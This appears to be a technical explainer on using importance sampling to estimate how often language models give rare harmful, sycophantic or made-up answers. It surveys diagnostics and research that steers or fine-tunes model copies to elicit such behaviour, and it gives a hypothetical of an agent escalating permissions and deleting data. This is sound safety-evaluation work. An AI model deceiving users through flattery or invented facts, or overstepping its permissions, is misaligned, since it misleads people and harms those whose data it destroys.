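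Truncated decoding can easily cause the same mistake in language models. In the earlier example, the target model opens its reply with "Sorry", "I" or "Sure" with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Suppose that every reply starting with "Sure" is harmful, as is one in eight of those starting with "I", so μ = 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. A proposal that favours harmful answers might give "Sure" a probability of 0.96. If the evaluator leaves top-p at 0.95, the software keeps only "Sure". Every sampled reply is then harmful, but the estimate converges on 0.02 because it misses the harmful replies that start with "I", which make up a third of μ.

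Truncation can also cause a large error in the other direction. It rescales the remaining probabilities, so the proposal's true probability for each sampled token is higher than the network's original value. If the evaluator uses the original values in the weights, every weight is too large. When truncation keeps 97% of the probability at each step, the weight of a 200-token output is too large by a factor of 1/0.97²⁰⁰, or about 440.

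Truncation in the target model causes no bias as long as the weights account for it. An output that the target model can't produce has p(y) = 0, so its weight is zero. Applying the same top-k setting to both models can cause bias, however, because a token in the target model's top 40 may fall outside the proposal's top 40 and never be sampled. The simplest solution is to sample from the proposal without truncation and compute p(y) with the target model's actual settings.

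Angell and colleagues also avoid zero probabilities in the proposal by replacing its probabilities for each token with a weighted average of its own and the target model's, where the target model has weight α. Any output y of m tokens that the target model can produce then has a proposal probability of at least αᵐ × p(y). This removes the bias, but with α = 0.1 and 100 tokens the guaranteed minimum is only 10⁻¹⁰⁰ × p(y), which puts no practical limit on the importance weights.

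Mixing whole outputs gives a much stronger guarantee. If the evaluator draws 10% of the outputs entirely from the target model and calculates q(y) for the mixture, then q(y) is at least 0.1 × p(y) and no weight can exceed 10. In the two-route example, this reduces the number of samples needed for a 10% relative standard error from 25 million to about 4.2 million. Plain sampling needs only a quarter as many, because just a tenth of the mixture's draws have a realistic chance of taking route B.

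## How can one tell that an importance sampling estimate has failed?

Most checks on an importance sampling run measure how uneven the sampled weights are. They work when the run contains at least a few outputs with large weights. If the proposal has missed part of the event, the sampled weights can still be nearly even, so passing these checks doesn't show that the estimate is right.

### Effective sample size

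The effective sample size of N weighted samples is

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

The effective sample size equals the number of samples, N, when all the weights are the same. Four samples with weights of 97, 1, 1 and 1 have an effective sample size of only 1.06, because the first sample determines nearly the whole average.

The sums can include all samples or only hits. The result for all samples shows how closely the proposal matches the target model in general, which for a rare harmful answer mostly means how closely the two match on refusals. Plain sampling gets a perfect score because every weight is 1, even if it produces no hits and therefore an estimate of zero.

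The hits-only version is more relevant because it isn't affected by how much the proposal amplifies the event as a whole. Yang, Mittal and colleagues show that with unlimited samples, the hits-only effective sample size divided by the number of hits is 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the measure of uneven coverage in the variance formula above. This ratio is always 100% when there is only one hit, so it means little without the number of hits.

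In the two-route example above, route B makes up half of μ, but the proposal takes it only once in a million draws. A typical run of 1,000 samples has about 500 route A hits, each with a weight of 0.0001, and no route B hits. Its hits-only effective sample size is

(500 × 0.0001)² / (500 × 0.0001²) = 500.

This is a perfect score, yet the estimate misses half of μ. The true ratio is 0.0008%, so the 500 hits are equivalent to about 0.004 equally weighted ones. The all-samples version is no better, because it would be about 50% with or without route B, however many samples the evaluator drew.

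### The largest weight and the average weight

The largest weight's share of the estimate is the largest weight among the hits divided by the sum of the hits' weights. If this share is s, the hits-only effective sample size is between 1/s and 1/s², so a share of 20% means between 5 and 25 effective hits. The evaluator can also read the output with the largest weight, which can expose a mistake by the judge. In the two-route example, a refusal has a weight of about 2, which is 20,000 times the weight of a route A answer. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000 samples, the estimate rises from half of μ to about 20 times μ, and that refusal accounts for 98% of it.

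Both checks work well on the 500-token example in the previous section, where the weights vary smoothly over many orders of magnitude. A typical run of 22,000 samples would get roughly a quarter of its estimate from one output and have an effective sample size of around ten, so an evaluator would know not to trust the estimate.

The average weight over all samples, including those outside the event, should be 1 if the proposal can produce every output that the target model can:

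Σ q(y) × p(y)/q(y) = Σ p(y) = 1.

This check is good at finding software errors. The truncation mistake described earlier, which makes the weights of 200-token outputs 440 times too large, would give an average of about 440. But missing part of a rare event barely changes the average. Without route B, the expected average is 0.99995, while the random error in an average of 1,000 weights is about 0.03, or 600 times the shortfall from 1.

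A low average weight isn't always a bad sign, either. The ideal proposal never produces a refusal, so all its weights, and therefore their average, equal μ. For the same reason, an evaluator shouldn't divide the estimate by the average weight, because with the ideal proposal the result would be 1 instead of μ. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) describes this division as standard in Bayesian statistics, where the target probabilities are often known only up to a constant.

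| Check on 1,000 samples | No route B answer (99.9% of runs) | One route B answer (0.1% of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size, all samples | 500 of 1,000 | 244 of 1,000 |
| Effective sample size, hits only | 500 of 500 | 1.002 of 501 |
| Largest weight's share | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| Average weight | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Estimate relative to μ | 0.5 | 500 |

The hits-only checks flag a problem only in runs that happen to draw route B. An evaluator who discarded those runs and tried again would remove every overestimate, and the estimates they kept would average half of μ.

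### The Pareto k diagnostic

Pareto k describes how heavy the upper tail of the weights is. Vehtari and colleagues take the M largest of S weights, where M is the smaller of S/5 and 3√S, and fit them with a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for the largest values in a sample. The shape parameter of this distribution is k. When k is positive, the mean of wᵃ is finite only for powers a below 1/k. The variance is therefore finite if k is below 0.5, and even the mean is infinite if k is 1 or more.

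Vehtari and colleagues recommend a warning when the fitted k exceeds 0.7. In their simulations, the error shrank more slowly with added samples when k was higher, with no sudden change at 0.5. At k = 0.7, drawing ten times as many samples reduced the squared error by a factor of about four, compared with ten for ordinary sampling. They also found that the effective sample size computed from the raw weights is highly unreliable once k is above 0.5.

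Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, applied the same thresholds to approximations used in Bayesian statistics. They note that the true k can't exceed 1, because the average weight is finite, but that a fitted k can, and that a fitted k above 1 indicates even worse performance. They also note that a negative k means the weights have an upper limit.

Language models with a maximum output length have such a limit, so k would turn negative in a sample large enough to reach it. The fitted k is still useful because it describes the weights at the current sample size. In one simulation by Vehtari and colleagues, k was 0.64 with 100 samples and fell to −0.28 as the sample grew. In the 500-token example, a fit to 22,000 samples would give a k well above 1.

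For rare events, the evaluator should fit k to the hits alone. For quantities that can be zero, Vehtari and colleagues suggest a general formula, which here multiplies a hit's weight by √2 and leaves other weights unchanged. In the two-route example, the largest values under this formula would all belong to refusals. Fitting to the hits doesn't reveal route B either, because 500 identical weights have no tail.

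### Why severe under-coverage is hard to measure

Yang, Mittal and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small artificial event and a proposal that concentrated on one side of it. They drew repeated batches of samples and estimated the chi-square divergence, χ², from each. Most batches contained no samples from the other side, so most estimates were far below the true value.

The outputs that the proposal draws too rarely contribute the most to χ². As coverage of an output gets worse, its contribution grows but fewer batches contain it, so estimates of χ² are least reliable where under-coverage is most severe. An estimate computed from the effective sample size of n hits also can't exceed n − 1, because the effective sample size is never below 1. In the two-route example, 500 hits can't give an estimate above 499, while the true value is about 125,000.

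The same batches gave accurate estimates of the reverse KL divergence. To compute it, one takes the ratio of the proposal's probability to the target model's, both conditional on the event, and averages its logarithm over hits from the proposal. The result depends mainly on outputs that the proposal produces often, so it is easy to estimate but insensitive to outputs that the proposal rarely or never produces. In the two-route example it is about 0.69, and it would be almost the same if the proposal took route B once in a trillion draws. Computing it also requires μ, and a run that used its own estimate of μ would get zero in this example. Yang, Mittal and colleagues use the reverse KL divergence to train proposals, but warn that it doesn't guarantee that the proposal covers the whole event.

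### Comparing independently built proposals

If two proposals give estimates that differ by much more than their standard errors, at least one estimate is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because both can be wrong by a similar amount. Suppose the evaluator builds a second proposal from answers that start as refusals and then comply. This proposal takes route B half the time and route A once in a million draws. A typical run gives an estimate of 0.00005, as the first proposal did. The two estimates agree to within a few percent, but both are about half of μ.

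A much better test is to compute the weights that the second proposal's hits would have had under the first, which takes one pass through the network per output. Route B answers would have a weight of 50, which is 500,000 times the weight of any hit the first proposal produced. The evaluator can then draw half the samples from each proposal, so that each route has a probability of about 0.25 of being sampled.

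Harmful answers from red-teaming or beam search can serve the same purpose. Hits from plain sampling are especially useful because they are random draws from the target model's distribution within the event, as in the condition from Beh and colleagues. In the two-route example, 30,000 plain samples have a 78% chance of including a route B answer, whereas a million draws from the first proposal have a 63% chance. At μ = 10⁻⁹, plain sampling is too slow to supply hits. Exchanging hits between methods can't reveal a route that none of them found, and proposals built from the same examples are likely to miss the same routes.

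### Mixing in the target model

A defensive mixture is a proposal that draws a fraction *a* of its outputs entirely from the target model. Its weights can't exceed 1/*a*, so it never needs more than about 1/*a* times as many samples as plain sampling for the same precision. This adds little computation, because importance sampling already requires each output's probability under both models.

Capping the weights at 10 doesn't stop the two-route proposal from missing route B. With a = 0.1, the mixture still takes that route with a probability of only 0.0000059, so 99.4% of runs of 1,000 samples miss it and give an estimate of half of μ, as before. When a route B answer appears, the estimate is about 85 times μ instead of 500 times.

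The cap also lets the evaluator put an upper limit on the probability of the hits a run has missed. Suppose they choose a weight threshold of 0.001 before sampling and then find no hits with weights above it. By the rule of three, the mixture's probability of producing such a hit is at most 3/N, so the target model's is at most 3/(aN), which is 0.03 for 1,000 samples and a = 0.1. The rule of three gives the same limit for 100 plain samples from the target model. About 100 of the 1,000 mixture samples came from the target model, so the other 900 don't tighten the limit.

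The token-by-token mixing that Angell and colleagues use has a much weaker cap, which grows exponentially with length. But their proposals can also switch to the target model after t tokens, which makes all later ratios equal 1. The cap is then (1/a)ᵗ, or 1,024 if a = 0.5 and the switch happens after ten tokens.

### Clipping and smoothing the weights

Clipping lowers every weight above a set level to that level. Vehtari and colleagues describe a rule that sets the level at √S times the average weight, where S is the number of samples. This makes the variance finite. The estimates are too low on average, but this bias disappears as the sample grows.

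Clipping can cause a large bias when much of μ comes from rarely drawn outputs. In the two-route example, suppose each sample outside the event counts as zero and a run contains one route B answer. The clipping rule cuts that answer's weight from 50 to about 1.6, and the estimate falls from 500 times μ to 16 times μ. The other 99.9% of runs are unaffected and still give half of μ. The average over all runs therefore drops from μ to about 0.52μ, because clipping removes nearly all of route B's contribution.

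Pareto smoothing replaces the M largest weights with the values expected from the fitted Pareto distribution, then caps them at the largest observed weight. It causes less bias than clipping because it spreads the large weights out instead of making them all equal. In simulations by Vehtari and colleagues, it usually had the smallest overall error of the three methods when k was between 0.5 and 0.7, and its error estimates were useful up to about 0.7. In their tests with up to 64 dimensions, where the proposal differed slightly from the target in each dimension, all three methods eventually failed as the number of dimensions grew. Smoothing can't correct for a missed route, because no smoothed weight is larger than the largest one in the run.

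### Scoring an estimator over repeated runs

Researchers can test an estimator by running it many times on an event whose probability they know. A common score is the mean squared relative error, the average of (μ̂/μ − 1)² over the runs, where μ̂ is the estimate and μ is the true probability. An underestimate adds at most 1 to the sum, while an estimate 100 times the true probability adds 9,801. The expected score can therefore depend almost entirely on extreme overestimates that are too rare to appear in the test.

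Suppose a researcher tests the two-route proposal with 100 runs of 1,000 samples each. There is a 90% chance that no run draws route B, and the measured score is then about 0.25. Plain sampling with the same number of samples scores about 10, so the proposal appears to be 40 times better, although its true score of about 250 is 25 times worse.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues found a similar reversal in real estimates for GPT-2. Their estimates were worst for the token "TheNitrome", which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, and were mostly too low. But the improvement over plain sampling, measured by mean squared relative error, was largest for this token.

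They instead use the 95th percentile of |log₁₀(μ̂/μ)| over repeated runs. A value of 1 means that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of μ. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error. The two-route proposal scores 0.3, correctly reflecting that nearly every run is off by a factor of two. If route B held 99% of μ instead of half, the score would be 2, but the measured mean squared relative error would still be only 0.98. However, the percentile doesn't measure how extreme the worst 5% of runs are.

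Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, argue for a proper scoring loss, meaning one whose expected value is lowest when an estimator gives its honest average estimate. Squared log error isn't proper. It rewards giving the geometric mean of the plausible values, which is lower than their average. Their own loss is

μ^(α−2) × ∫ (t − μ)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from μ to μ̂.

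The factor in front makes equal relative errors count about equally at every level of rarity. The setting α controls how heavily the loss penalises underestimates. Ignoring ε, a tenfold error in either direction gives a loss of about 3.0 at α = 1.5. Setting α = 2 gives the loss that Wu and Hilton used, which penalises underestimates more heavily.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when an estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton's loss is infinite in that case, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't have in practice. But adding ε makes the penalty for a zero estimate depend on the value of ε. With α = 1.5 and ε = 3.5 × 10⁻¹², the penalty is about 30 if μ is 10⁻⁹ and 3,400 if μ is 10⁻⁵. Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude, and the ranking of the methods they tested stayed the same.

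Parulekar and Liu compared their new method with an older one from Wu and Hilton on three small transformers. At α = 1.5, the new method was better on two of the models and tied on the third. At α = 2, which penalizes underestimates more heavily, the older method won because it tends to overestimate. Which estimator counts as more accurate can therefore depend on how much worse the researcher considers an underestimate to be.

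### When there is no reliable reference value

All these scores require a reference value for μ, and for most rare events the reference is also an estimate. The references that Parulekar and Liu used came from about 4.3 billion random inputs. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would have only about four hits among them, which gives the reference a relative standard error of about 48%. The methods' errors varied much more than that from token to token, so noise in the references doesn't explain the differences between them.

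Judged events are harder to check because they have no equivalent of the next-token formula that Yang, Mittal and colleagues used for their references. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 plain samples per request, so their smallest possible nonzero reference was 0.0001. They excluded requests with a reference of zero and raised all estimates below 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶.

Excluding the zeros makes the remaining references too high for the rarest events. If μ is 10⁻⁵, the reference has a 9.5% chance of being above zero, and any nonzero reference is at least ten times too high. An accurate estimate would then look like at least a tenfold underestimate. Raising the smallest estimates instead hides how far below the reference they were. The comparison is good evidence that the method works for probabilities of around 0.0001 and above, but it can't test much smaller ones.

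Some published estimates are far below this range. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 gives a harmful answer with probability 5.0 × 10⁻¹². Plain sampling would need 200 billion answers on average to produce one harmful answer. The estimate could be correct, but that depends on the proposal covering nearly all the ways Phi-4 might give a harmful answer.

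One more hit can greatly change such a small estimate. If the estimate came from 1,000 samples, the hits had a total weight of 5 × 10⁻⁹, so each was at least 200 million times as probable under the proposal as under Phi-4. Another hit with a weight of 0.001 would have raised the estimate to about 10⁻⁶. Such outputs could exist without appearing in the run if the proposal rarely produces them.

For the same request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B is zero. The rule of three doesn't give an upper limit on μ here, because the samples came from the proposal. Having no hits limits only the proposal's probability of producing the event, and limiting the target model's probability also requires a useful cap on the weights. If 10,000 plain samples had no hits, they would support an upper limit of 0.0003 for either model, whatever the proposal covers, but that limit is 60 million times the estimate for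 Phi-4.

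## Which proposals have worked on language models?

Boyd and colleagues used a proposal that works when an evaluator can list the allowed tokens at every step. For other events, researchers have to search for a proposal. Three teams have done this and checked their estimates against reference values.

| | Wu and Hilton | Angell and colleagues | Yang, Mittal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is random | The prompt | The answer to a fixed prompt | The output for a fixed prompt |
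| Event | A chosen token is the most probable next token | A judge finds the answer harmful, sycophantic or made up | Chosen tokens appear, or a simple classifier gives a high score |
| How they find the proposal | Gradients point to prompts that favour the token | They select among altered copies of the target model | They train a copy by gradient |
| Largest model | Four layers | 14 billion parameters | 2.6 billion parameters |
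| Reference values | About 4.3 billion random prompts | 10,000 plain samples per prompt | Next-token probabilities, or 512,000 plain samples |
| Rarest events checked | About 10⁻⁹ | About 10⁻⁴ | About 10⁻⁹ |

All three approaches need access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator can't use them on a closed model.

### Random prompts and one fixed answer

Wu and Hilton estimated how often a random prompt makes a chosen token the most probable next token, so their importance weights apply to prompts rather than outputs.

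Each method had a budget of 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model. With that many runs, plain sampling produces an average of 0.66 hits for a target of probability μ = 10⁻⁵ and 0.00007 for one of μ = 10⁻⁹, so it almost always returns an estimate of zero for the rarest targets.

One of their importance samplers treats each position in the prompt separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token would raise the target's logit, on average over the rest of the prompt. Writing s for that estimate, it draws the token at position i with probability proportional to

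pᵢ(token) × exp(s/τ),

where pᵢ is the original distribution and a smaller τ means stronger amplification. Because the positions are independent, the weights are easy to compute exactly. But this proposal can't represent combinations of tokens. If the target appears only when ten positions all contain "A" or all contain "B", a proposal that draws "A" and "B" equally often at each position gets a hit in only 2 of 1,024 draws.

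The other sampler can represent combinations because it scores whole prompts. It aims to draw a prompt x with probability proportional to p(x) × exp(s(x)/τ), where s(x) is the target's actual logit. It can't draw from this distribution directly, so it starts with a random prompt and repeatedly proposes an edit to one token. It accepts or rejects each edit by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which makes the chain of prompts follow the desired distribution in the long run. This adds two sources of error, since the chain may not run for long enough and the sampler must also estimate the unknown constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

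Wu and Hilton compared these samplers with two methods that extrapolate from the model's activations on ordinary prompts. The simpler method records the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, fits a normal distribution to the gaps and calculates how often the target would have the highest logit. If the target's logit is 12 below the highest on average, with a standard deviation of 2, the estimate is about 10⁻⁹. The second method splits each final activation into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines parts from different prompts, so that n prompts give n² artificial activations.

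Both importance samplers were more accurate than the extrapolation methods, which were more accurate than plain sampling. But the models had only one, two or four layers, and later work casts doubt on how well the samplers scale.

The chain is slow because it runs the model forwards and backwards for every proposed edit. *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs* (Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) added a quick gradient-based test that discards unpromising edits before the model runs. On the one-layer model, this cut the running time by 16.4% with similar accuracy. On GPT-2, both the original chain and the faster one gave estimates far from the reference values. Cao and colleagues suspect that the estimates were too low because, with μ near 10⁻⁹ and a limit of 2¹⁶ calls, the chain rarely reached the event.

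### Sampling from an altered copy of the model

Angell and colleagues fix the prompt and sample the answer. Their proposal is a copy of the target model, altered by activation steering to show the unwanted behaviour more often. Activation steering shifts a model's internal activations while it generates text and requires no retraining. Stronger steering produces more samples with the behaviour, but it also moves the copy's distribution further from the target model's, which makes the importance weights more uneven.

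The mixing weight α and the switch point, after which the target model writes the rest of the answer, can also be set to bring the copy closer to the target model. An early switch probably works best for behaviour that depends on how an answer opens, since the target model may well continue a harmful answer that the copy has started. But if the harm depends on a choice late in the answer, an early switch leaves that choice as rare as before.

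### Selection by the cross-entropy method

The team chose the three settings with the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for finding importance sampling proposals. It searches for the proposal with the smallest KL divergence from the ideal proposal q*, which is the target model's distribution conditional on the event. The same divergence determines the necessary sample size in Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem.

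For a proposal q with settings φ, the divergence is

average of ln q*(y) − average of ln q(y; φ), over outputs drawn from q*.

The first average doesn't depend on the settings, so only the second matters. Drawing from q* is impossible, but the evaluator can estimate the second average by importance sampling:

1. Generate a pool of k answers, using randomly chosen settings for each one.
2. Run the judge on every answer and compute the weight w of each hit, which is its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the procedure that generated the pool.
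3. For each candidate φ, calculate −(1/k) × Σ w(y) × ln q(y; φ) over the hits.
4. Choose the candidate with the lowest score.

The unknown μ would only multiply every score by the same constant, so the evaluator can leave it out. The evaluator uses the same pool of samples for every candidate, so scoring another one requires no new samples.

To see how this balances hits against weights, suppose the event consists of two outputs, a and b, with probabilities 0.00001 and 0.00009 under the target model.

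| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Probability of b | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Share of draws that are hits | 10.1% | 2% |
| Expected cross-entropy score, divided by μ | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Samples for a relative standard error of 10% | 80,900 | 8,100 |

Candidate 1 produces five times as many hits but needs ten times as many samples, because it rarely draws the output that makes up 90% of μ. The cross-entropy score correctly ranks candidate 2 higher.

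The score reflects only the hits in the pool. If every pooled hit in the earlier two-route example came from route A, the method would favour settings that concentrate on route A and give no sign that route B exists.

Angell and colleagues chose the settings using 10% of their 313 harmful requests, then used one proposal per target model for all requests. If the scores are added across requests, each request counts roughly in proportion to its μ, so the requests that most often lead to harm largely determine the settings. These settings may work poorly for the rarest cases.

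### How the estimates compared with plain sampling

For each request, the team drew 1,000 answers from the proposal and compared the resulting estimate with one from 10,000 plain samples. The two estimates were close for most requests. The team reports that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. At that probability, 500 plain samples have only a 5% chance of containing at least one hit.

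The factor of 10 to 20 is the ratio between the sizes of samples that gave similar estimates, so it isn't a direct measurement of how much the variance fell. It also leaves out the work of running both models for every token before the switch, and of generating and judging the pool.

The trade-off between hits and weights also appeared in practice. The team compared the selected proposal with others that used different steering strengths, drawing 500 samples from each. The selected proposal had the lowest mean squared error for every target model. But mean squared error measures absolute error, so requests with a high μ dominate it. The result is therefore good evidence that selection helps with those requests, but weaker evidence that it helps with the rare ones.

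The researchers ran another check using the reworded requests described earlier. For each of 100 requests, they took the paraphrase with the highest importance sampling estimate and drew 100 plain samples from the target model.

| Model | Original requests with a harmful answer | Highest-scoring paraphrases with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |
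| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |

These samples came from the target model itself, so they don't depend on the importance weights. They show that the method found riskier wordings, and that the high estimates didn't result only from picking the largest of 25 noisy values. They can't show whether the very low estimates for some original wordings were right.

Angell and colleagues also tested two behaviours that don't involve harmful requests, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). They used 20 leading questions for each, with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as target models. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the behaviour and for coherence, and an answer counted as a hit only if both scores were at least 50. The coherence requirement excludes garbled answers, which steering can produce.

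Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behaviour on these questions. The researchers chose questions that would produce the behaviours often enough to check, so the test doesn't cover ordinary questions, where either behaviour might be far rarer.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, reports that a newer extrapolation method beat importance sampling on Qwen 3 4B. The methods had to separate prompts that produced at least one harmful answer in 100,000 samples from those that produced none. A method can do well at this and still give inaccurate probabilities, because it only needs to rank the prompts correctly.

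### Training a proposal without any hits

Both the steering and the selection in this approach rely on examples of the behaviour. At μ = 10⁻⁹, the target model would produce one example per billion outputs on average. Yang, Mittal and colleagues developed Iterative Unalignment, which can start without examples. It uses LoRA to train a copy of the target model to produce the behaviour. LoRA adds a small set of trainable weights to a model and leaves the original ones fixed.

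A yes-or-no event gives training nothing to work with while every output is a miss. The method therefore uses a surrogate, a differentiable score that should rise as the event becomes more likely. For the event "token v appears in an output of m tokens", the surrogate is the average log-probability that the copy gives to v:

S(y) = (1/m) × Σ ln q(v | tokens so far), over all m steps.

This score is informative even if v never appears, because the copy gives v some probability at every step. The surrogate guides only the training. The final estimate counts real hits and weights them exactly, so an imperfect surrogate can make the estimate noisier but can't bias it, as long as the proposal can produce every output in the event.

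Maximising S alone would ruin the proposal, because a copy that outputs v at every step would get the highest possible score. That copy would produce the event every time, but always through the same output, which the target model almost never generates, so the estimate would be far too low.

The method therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the target model. At each step of a sampled output, it computes the KL divergence between the copy's next-token distribution q and the target model's distribution p, then adds up the results:

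R(y) = Σ Σ q(u | tokens so far) × ln[q(u | tokens so far)/p(u | tokens so far)], where the sums run over all steps and all possible next tokens u.

This is the reverse KL divergence introduced earlier, applied here to all the copy's outputs, not only to hits. Using the whole next-token distribution gives much more information per output than using only the sampled tokens.

The procedure is as follows:

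1. Draw 128 outputs from the current copy.
2. Adjust the trainable weights to raise the average of S(y) − λR(y), where λ is the strength of the penalty.
3. Compute the effective sample size, and raise λ if it is below a set level or lower λ if it is above.
4. After 300 rounds, stop training and draw new outputs for the estimate.

Step 3 uses the effective sample size of the whole batch, with a target of 0.5% of the batch, until 10% of the outputs are hits. It then uses the effective sample size of the hits alone, with a target of 10% of the hits.

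### Too little and too much regularisation

The penalty, which acts as a regulariser, limits both how unevenly the copy covers the event and how often it produces it. If r is the share of the copy's outputs that are hits, Yang, Mittal and colleagues show that the average penalty equals

r ln(r/μ) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − μ)) + r × (divergence within the event) + (1 − r) × (divergence outside it).

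The first two terms are the divergence that amplification itself requires. For μ = 10⁻⁹ and r = 0.5, they total about 9.7, even if the copy matches the target model perfectly within the event and outside it. If λ is large, the penalty on this divergence is too high, so the copy stays close to the target model and hits remain scarce.

In experiments with a fixed λ, too little regularisation made the copy concentrate on the outputs that the surrogate favoured most, and the estimates were severely low. With too much regularisation, many batches contained no hits. The best strength depends on the event's rarity and the output length, and it changes during training, so the method adjusts λ throughout.

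Which outputs the penalty covers also matters. Computing it on samples from the target model failed because those samples almost never contain the event. Applying it only to the copy's hits also worked worse, because the copy then has no penalty until the first hits appear. The direction of the KL divergence seemed to matter less, as long as it was computed on the copy's own outputs. In one test with a profanity classifier, the average estimate was 0.98μ with the reverse divergence and 0.94μ with the forward one.

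Adjusting λ can't restore a route that the surrogate neglects.

### Accuracy and cost

The team tested the method on 319 events with GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the events were the appearance of a single token, and the rarest had probabilities of about 10⁻⁹. In one example, a token that had a 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ probability of appearing in a 10-token output from GPT-2 Small appeared in 26% of the trained copy's outputs, about 18 million times as often.

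The table gives averages for GPT-2 Small and single-token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. To meet the requirement, 95% of estimates must fall within a factor of ten of μ.

| Output length | Samples from the trained copy | Plain samples | Time including training | Time for plain sampling | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 349 | 87 million | 4 minutes | 4.7 days | 1,750 times |
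| 30 tokens | 255 | 77 million | 11 minutes | 12 days | 1,660 times |
| 50 tokens | 1,103 | 92 million | 37 minutes | 25 days | 949 times |

The method was still more than 800 times faster when the team required greater accuracy, down to estimates within a factor of about three. They didn't test stricter requirements, and the saving in samples was already shrinking as the requirement tightened. The results therefore support using the method to find μ's order of magnitude, but not to measure μ to within 10%.

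Estimates from fewer samples are less accurate. With 128 samples per estimate, the average 95th-percentile error was about 1.2 orders of magnitude for GPT-2 Small events between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, so about one estimate in 20 was wrong by more than a factor of 15. If 30% of a copy's outputs were hits and their true effective sample size matched the 10% target, the relative standard error at 128 samples would be about 50%. The observed errors were larger, which suggests that the true weights were often more uneven than they appeared during training.

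Training takes up most of the time, so the method is worth using only for rare events. For 10-token outputs from GPT-2 Small it took 213 seconds, long enough to draw about 46,000 plain samples. Plain sampling needs about 3/μ samples to estimate a probability μ within a factor of ten, so it is faster for single-token events unless μ is below roughly 6 × 10⁻⁵.

For example, with the profanity classifier at its strictest threshold, where μ was 8.6 × 10⁻⁵, the trained copy of GPT-2 Small needed 64 samples, compared with 34,858 for plain sampling. But drawing the 34,858 samples would take only about 160 seconds, which is less than the training time for a single-token event.

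### Larger models and harder events

For 10-token outputs and single-token events in the same range of rarity, Gemma-2 needed an average of 1,445 samples for factor-of-ten accuracy, about four times as many as GPT-2 Small. Its larger vocabulary, with 256,000 tokens compared with about 50,000, may be one reason. Plain sampling would still have needed 135 million samples. The team didn't test Gemma-2 on longer outputs, so it is unclear how model size and output length together affect the number of samples needed.

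The advantage shrank much more when the event required several tokens. The team compared two versions of such an event in 10-token outputs from GPT-2 Small. In one, the words "the", "was" and "connect" had to appear in that order, and in the other they could appear in any order.

| | In that order | In any order |
|---|---|---|
| Event probability | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Samples from the trained copy | 1,152 | 4,096 |
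| Plain samples | 2.4 million | 805,000 |
| Reduction in total computation | 35 times | 11 times |

The any-order event is three times as likely, yet the trained copy needs more than three times as many samples for it. The copy has to cover all six orders in which the three words can appear. Harmful answers can probably vary in far more ways.

A more flexible proposal seems to help, since restricted versions trained to add only a fixed vector to the model's activations or its logits were less accurate on 50-token outputs than the version with LoRA. Searching for similar vectors with the cross-entropy method gave large savings over plain sampling at some accuracy levels for 10-token outputs, but no measurable gain for 50-token outputs.

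This is consistent with the success of the cross-entropy method with steered copies, because Angell and colleagues used it to tune a few settings of copies that already showed the behaviour. Yang, Mittal and colleagues used it to find the whole alteration, for much rarer events. Their version also ranked outputs by the surrogate and ignored the importance weights. When they tried a weighted version with LoRA, the copies barely amplified the event. One token with a probability of about 10⁻⁵ appeared once in 64,000 outputs.

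### From tokens to judged behaviour

Single-token events suit Iterative Unalignment unusually well because the token's log-probability is an obvious surrogate. For harmful behaviour, the evaluator has to find a surrogate, and Yang, Mittal and colleagues suggest scoring something that the event requires. For example, if the event is an AI agent gaining elevated permissions and then deleting important data, the surrogate could be the probability of the delete command.

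That surrogate would also favour attempts that fail for lack of permission. These false positives waste samples but do little other damage, because they count as misses in the final estimate. A surrogate that leaves out one way of deleting the data is worse, because the proposal may then almost never produce deletions of that kind, and the estimate will usually be too low.

In a small experiment, the researchers tested how a mismatch between the proposal and the event affects the method's error. They trained a proposal to produce "connect" and used it to estimate the probabilities of other events. Some of these events also required additional words, while others allowed alternatives to "connect". The error was smallest for the event the proposal was trained on and grew as the events became stricter or looser. The researchers describe the result as preliminary, and none of their events involved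 a judge that assesses a whole answer.

The team didn't compare Iterative Unalignment with the steered copies, because steering needs examples of the behaviour and selecting the settings needs hits. The two approaches have therefore been tested under mostly different conditions. Iterative Unalignment has worked at a probability of 10⁻⁹, but only on short outputs and easily defined events. The successful tests of steered copies covered realistic behaviour in chat models, only at probabilities that plain sampling could check.

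The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Angell and colleagues used one proposal for all 313 requests to a model, whereas Iterative Unalignment trains a new one for each event. Training took 45 minutes for 10-token outputs from Gemma-2. At that rate, training separate proposals for 313 requests would take almost ten days on one GPU, and longer answers would add to that time.

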